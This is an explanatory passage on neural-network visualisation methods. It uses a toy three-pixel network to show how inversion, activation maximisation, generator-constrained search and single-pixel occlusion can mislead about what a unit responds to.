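Now suppose all natural images have the form (y, y/2, y), and someone trains an inversion network on them. The code of such an image is (y/2, 0, y/2), so the code (1, 0, 1) occurs only when y = 2. The expected pre-image, the average of all natural images with this code, is therefore (2, 1, 2).

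This reconstruction is perfect, but pixel 3 comes entirely from the training images. Changing pixel 3 of the original to 0 leaves the code the same, so the network still returns (2, 1, 2) when we invert again. Dosovitskiy and Brox did the same kind of test with a recoloured apple, but their reconstruction changed along with the original.

The output h = 1 is compatible with (0.5, 0, x₃), (1.25, 0.5, x₃), (2, 1, x₃) and many other images. But for natural images h = y/2, so a network trained to invert h would also return (2, 1, 2), reconstructing all three pixels perfectly from a single number. A good reconstruction from a trained inverter therefore shows that the code distinguishes this natural image from other natural images, but not that it determines each detail.

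### Maximising the output

Without a limit on the pixels, h has no maximum, so each pixel here can range only from 0 to 2.

If the search starts from an image in which pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2, the derivative is (2, −3, 0) throughout. The search therefore raises pixel 1 to 2, lowers pixel 2 to 0 and leaves pixel 3 unchanged, ending at (2, 0, x₃) with h = 4. Repeating it from different starting points gives pictures that agree on the first two pixels and differ in the third, which correctly shows that the output responds only to the first two.

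However, if pixel 2 starts brighter, the output is −x₁ and the search can only darken pixel 1, so it gets stuck at h = 0. Half of all random starting points have this problem, so one has to compare the activations that different searches reach before comparing their pictures.

The output weights (2, 1, −1) also show why inversion cannot replace this search. HOGgle, an older inversion method for the HOG descriptor, can visualise an object detector by setting its negative weights to zero and inverting the result as if it were a code. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that usually no image has such a code. In the three-pixel network, the code would be (2, 1, 0), which no image can produce because pixel 1 would have to be brighter than pixel 2 and pixel 2 brighter than pixel 1. Activation maximisation avoids this problem and also takes the negative weight into account.

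#### Restricting the search to a generator

A generator that draws only natural images turns a number y between 0 and 2 into (y, y/2, y). The chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to y:

2 × 1 + (−3) × ½ + 0 × 1 = 0.5

The result is positive, so the search raises y to 2 and returns (2, 1, 2) with h = 1.

Of all natural images, this one produces the highest output. But only pixel 1 is bright because it raises the output. Pixel 2 lowers it, and the generator brightens pixel 2 only because it cannot brighten pixel 1 alone. Pixel 3 has no effect. A unit that computed only x₃ would have produced the same picture.

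A more flexible generator, which draws (y, z, y) from two separate numbers, removes one of these errors. If y starts above z, the search raises y, lowers z and returns (2, 0, 2), with h = 4. Pixel 2 is now correct, but pixel 3 is still bright because the generator gives it the same value as pixel 1 and it has no effect on h. DGN-AM's generator is closer to this second version. It has 4,096 inputs, and the controls with cut-up and recoloured photographs showed that it can produce images unlike normal photographs. It may therefore be better at leaving out details that lower the activation than details that have no effect on it.

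### Changing one pixel at a time

The simplest way to check the generated image (2, 1, 2) is to change one pixel and run the network again. The table shows h after each change, compared with 1 for the unchanged image.

| Pixel changed | New value 0 | New value 1 | New value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel 3 never affects the output, and setting pixel 2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4. These two results reveal both misleading details in the picture. The generator cannot change either pixel alone, because lowering y darkens all three together.

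Zeiler and Fergus did the same kind of test when they covered part of a photograph with a grey square. Grün and colleagues describe such methods as treating the network as a black box, since they require only its response, not its weights.

The new value matters as much as the choice of pixel, just as the colour of a covering square does on photographs. In the extreme case in the middle column, the "grey square" has the value 1. Covering pixel 2 then changes nothing, because the pixel already has that value, and this would suggest that the pixel is irrelevant. Random values are safer only if one looks at the individual results. With values spread evenly between 0 and 2, h for pixel 2 again averages exactly 1, although single results range from −2 to 4.

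A test of whether the lawn mower unit responds to grass should therefore replace the grass with several other backgrounds, such as gravel, snow and a plain floor. If the activation falls with each one, the unit probably responds to the grass.

#### Edited images and natural images

An edited image may be unlike any image the network was trained on. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that a network's behaviour outside the set of natural images is of comparatively little interest, because people apply networks to natural images. On this view, the output of 4 for (2, 0, 2) is of little interest, since no natural image in the example exceeds 1.

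The objection is fair if the goal is to predict how the network responds to ordinary photographs. For images of the form (y, y/2, y), the output always equals pixel 2. Someone who saw only the generated picture could correctly guess that (2, 1, 2) gives a higher output than (1, 0.5, 1), and would do well in Borowski and colleagues' test with two photographs. They could get the right answer by looking only at pixel 2, which lowers the output, or only at pixel 3, which has no effect on it.

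The same reasoning fails when the usual connection between the pixels breaks. For (2, 1.5, 2), pixel 2 is brighter than before, but h falls from 1 to −0.5. This matters when a network is given images of mowers in a shop instead of on a lawn. Displaying the strongest natural images would not have helped, because their pixels have the same connection as those in the generated image.

### What three pixels leave out

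The example has no pooling, so it cannot show how switches copy positions from a photograph. It also has too few filters to reproduce the image recovery that Nie and colleagues found with guided backpropagation. Here, guided backpropagation gives (2, −2, 0), which does not resemble the input, (2, 1, 2).

Real photographs also vary far more than the natural images in the example, which differ only in brightness. Each code in the example belongs to exactly one natural image, so the inversion network never has to average several images.

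Single edits work well here because each relevant pixel affects the output on its own. They can fail for a unit that computes the larger of x₁ and x₃. For the image (2, 1, 2), its activation is 2, and it stays at 2 if one sets either pixel 1 or pixel 3 to 0. It drops only if one sets both to 0. Similarly, a unit that responds to either a dog's eyes or its nose could stay active when one removes either feature alone, so one also has to remove features in combination. There are only seven combinations to try with three pixels, but more than a million with 20 regions of a photograph.
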